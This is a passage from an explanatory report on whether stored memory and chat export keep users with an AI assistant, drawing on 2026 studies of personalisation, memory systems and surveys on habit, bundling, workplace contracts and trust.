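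*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment from Google DeepMind, analysed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. People were randomly assigned a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, one that received their answers to a survey, or one that had no information about them. Participants noticed the personalisation. They found the chatbot more useful and felt closer to it as the days passed, but these ratings rose about as fast without memory as with it.

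This suggests that some apparent attachment to memory is familiarity, which an export can't transfer. However, five conversations are far fewer than Marta's 1,400, and the experiment didn't offer participants a rival assistant. In an additional analysis, the number of personal details people revealed grew faster in the group with memory. If that continues over months, memory could increase lock-in by encouraging people to build up more context.

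The value of stored context also depends on whether the assistant uses it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested how well different memory systems help an assistant follow a user's preferences about how it interacts with them. The assistant's work scored 3.20 to 3.34 with three systems that search for relevant memories, about the same as with no memory (3.19 to 3.39), and about 3.6 with a system that keeps memories in files. All four systems had stored the user's objections, but only the file-based one showed them to the model. A user loses little by leaving an assistant that doesn't use its stored context, and loses more as memory systems improve.

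Users also seem to value some layers more than others. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 people who used ChatGPT for software work, participants preferred memory limited to a project over memory about them personally. Current import tools leave project files behind, which is inconvenient for people who switch. Awan and colleagues found that long-term memory was the second most requested improvement, after image and video generation. This suggests that some users in late 2025 didn't yet have the memory they wanted and so had little of it to lose by switching.

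No published study appears to have measured whether people are more likely to change assistants when they can take their context with them, and none of these surveys represents users in the EU. Google's staggered release of its import tools could allow a comparison between countries. But in Europe the tools arrived together with Gemini's memory feature, so it would be hard to tell which attracted new users.

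### Other reasons people stay

Habit may matter as much as stored context. Zou asked people to rate reasons for their choice of assistant on a five-point scale. People who mainly use Claude gave habit the lowest rating of any group, 3.3, and people who mainly use Gemini gave switching costs the lowest, 2.9. Neither reason therefore looks negligible for users of any major assistant. First impressions can also last. One participant in the diary study still trusted Claude most for writing because its style had seemed calm and clear the first time, while ChatGPT's had seemed showy.

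Bundles and default settings also keep people with an assistant. Google and Microsoft include their assistants, Gemini and Copilot, in their office software, so a user may have to leave a familiar email or word processing program to get the same convenience from a rival. Moure and colleagues argue that bundling also gives the company more data about each user. Exporting old chats does not change these effects, although the DMA's rules on access to phones can reduce the advantage of a built-in assistant.

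At work, someone else often chooses the assistant. Zou found that only 28% of Copilot's paying users had bought their own plan, compared with 79% of ChatGPT's. The others used a plan from an employer or school. An employee who prefers Claude can't cancel the company's Copilot contract. Before switching, the company has to consider staff training, security checks and the remaining contract term as well as the stored data.

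Finally, people may not know that a rival would suit them better. In Zou's survey, 41% of people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Part of the gap probably exists because people who already trust an assistant are more likely to try it. But if use builds trust, many people underestimate the rival's advantage until they have tried it. Portability can help even before anyone decides to leave, because a user who imports old chats can ask both assistants the same question and compare answers that draw on the same history.
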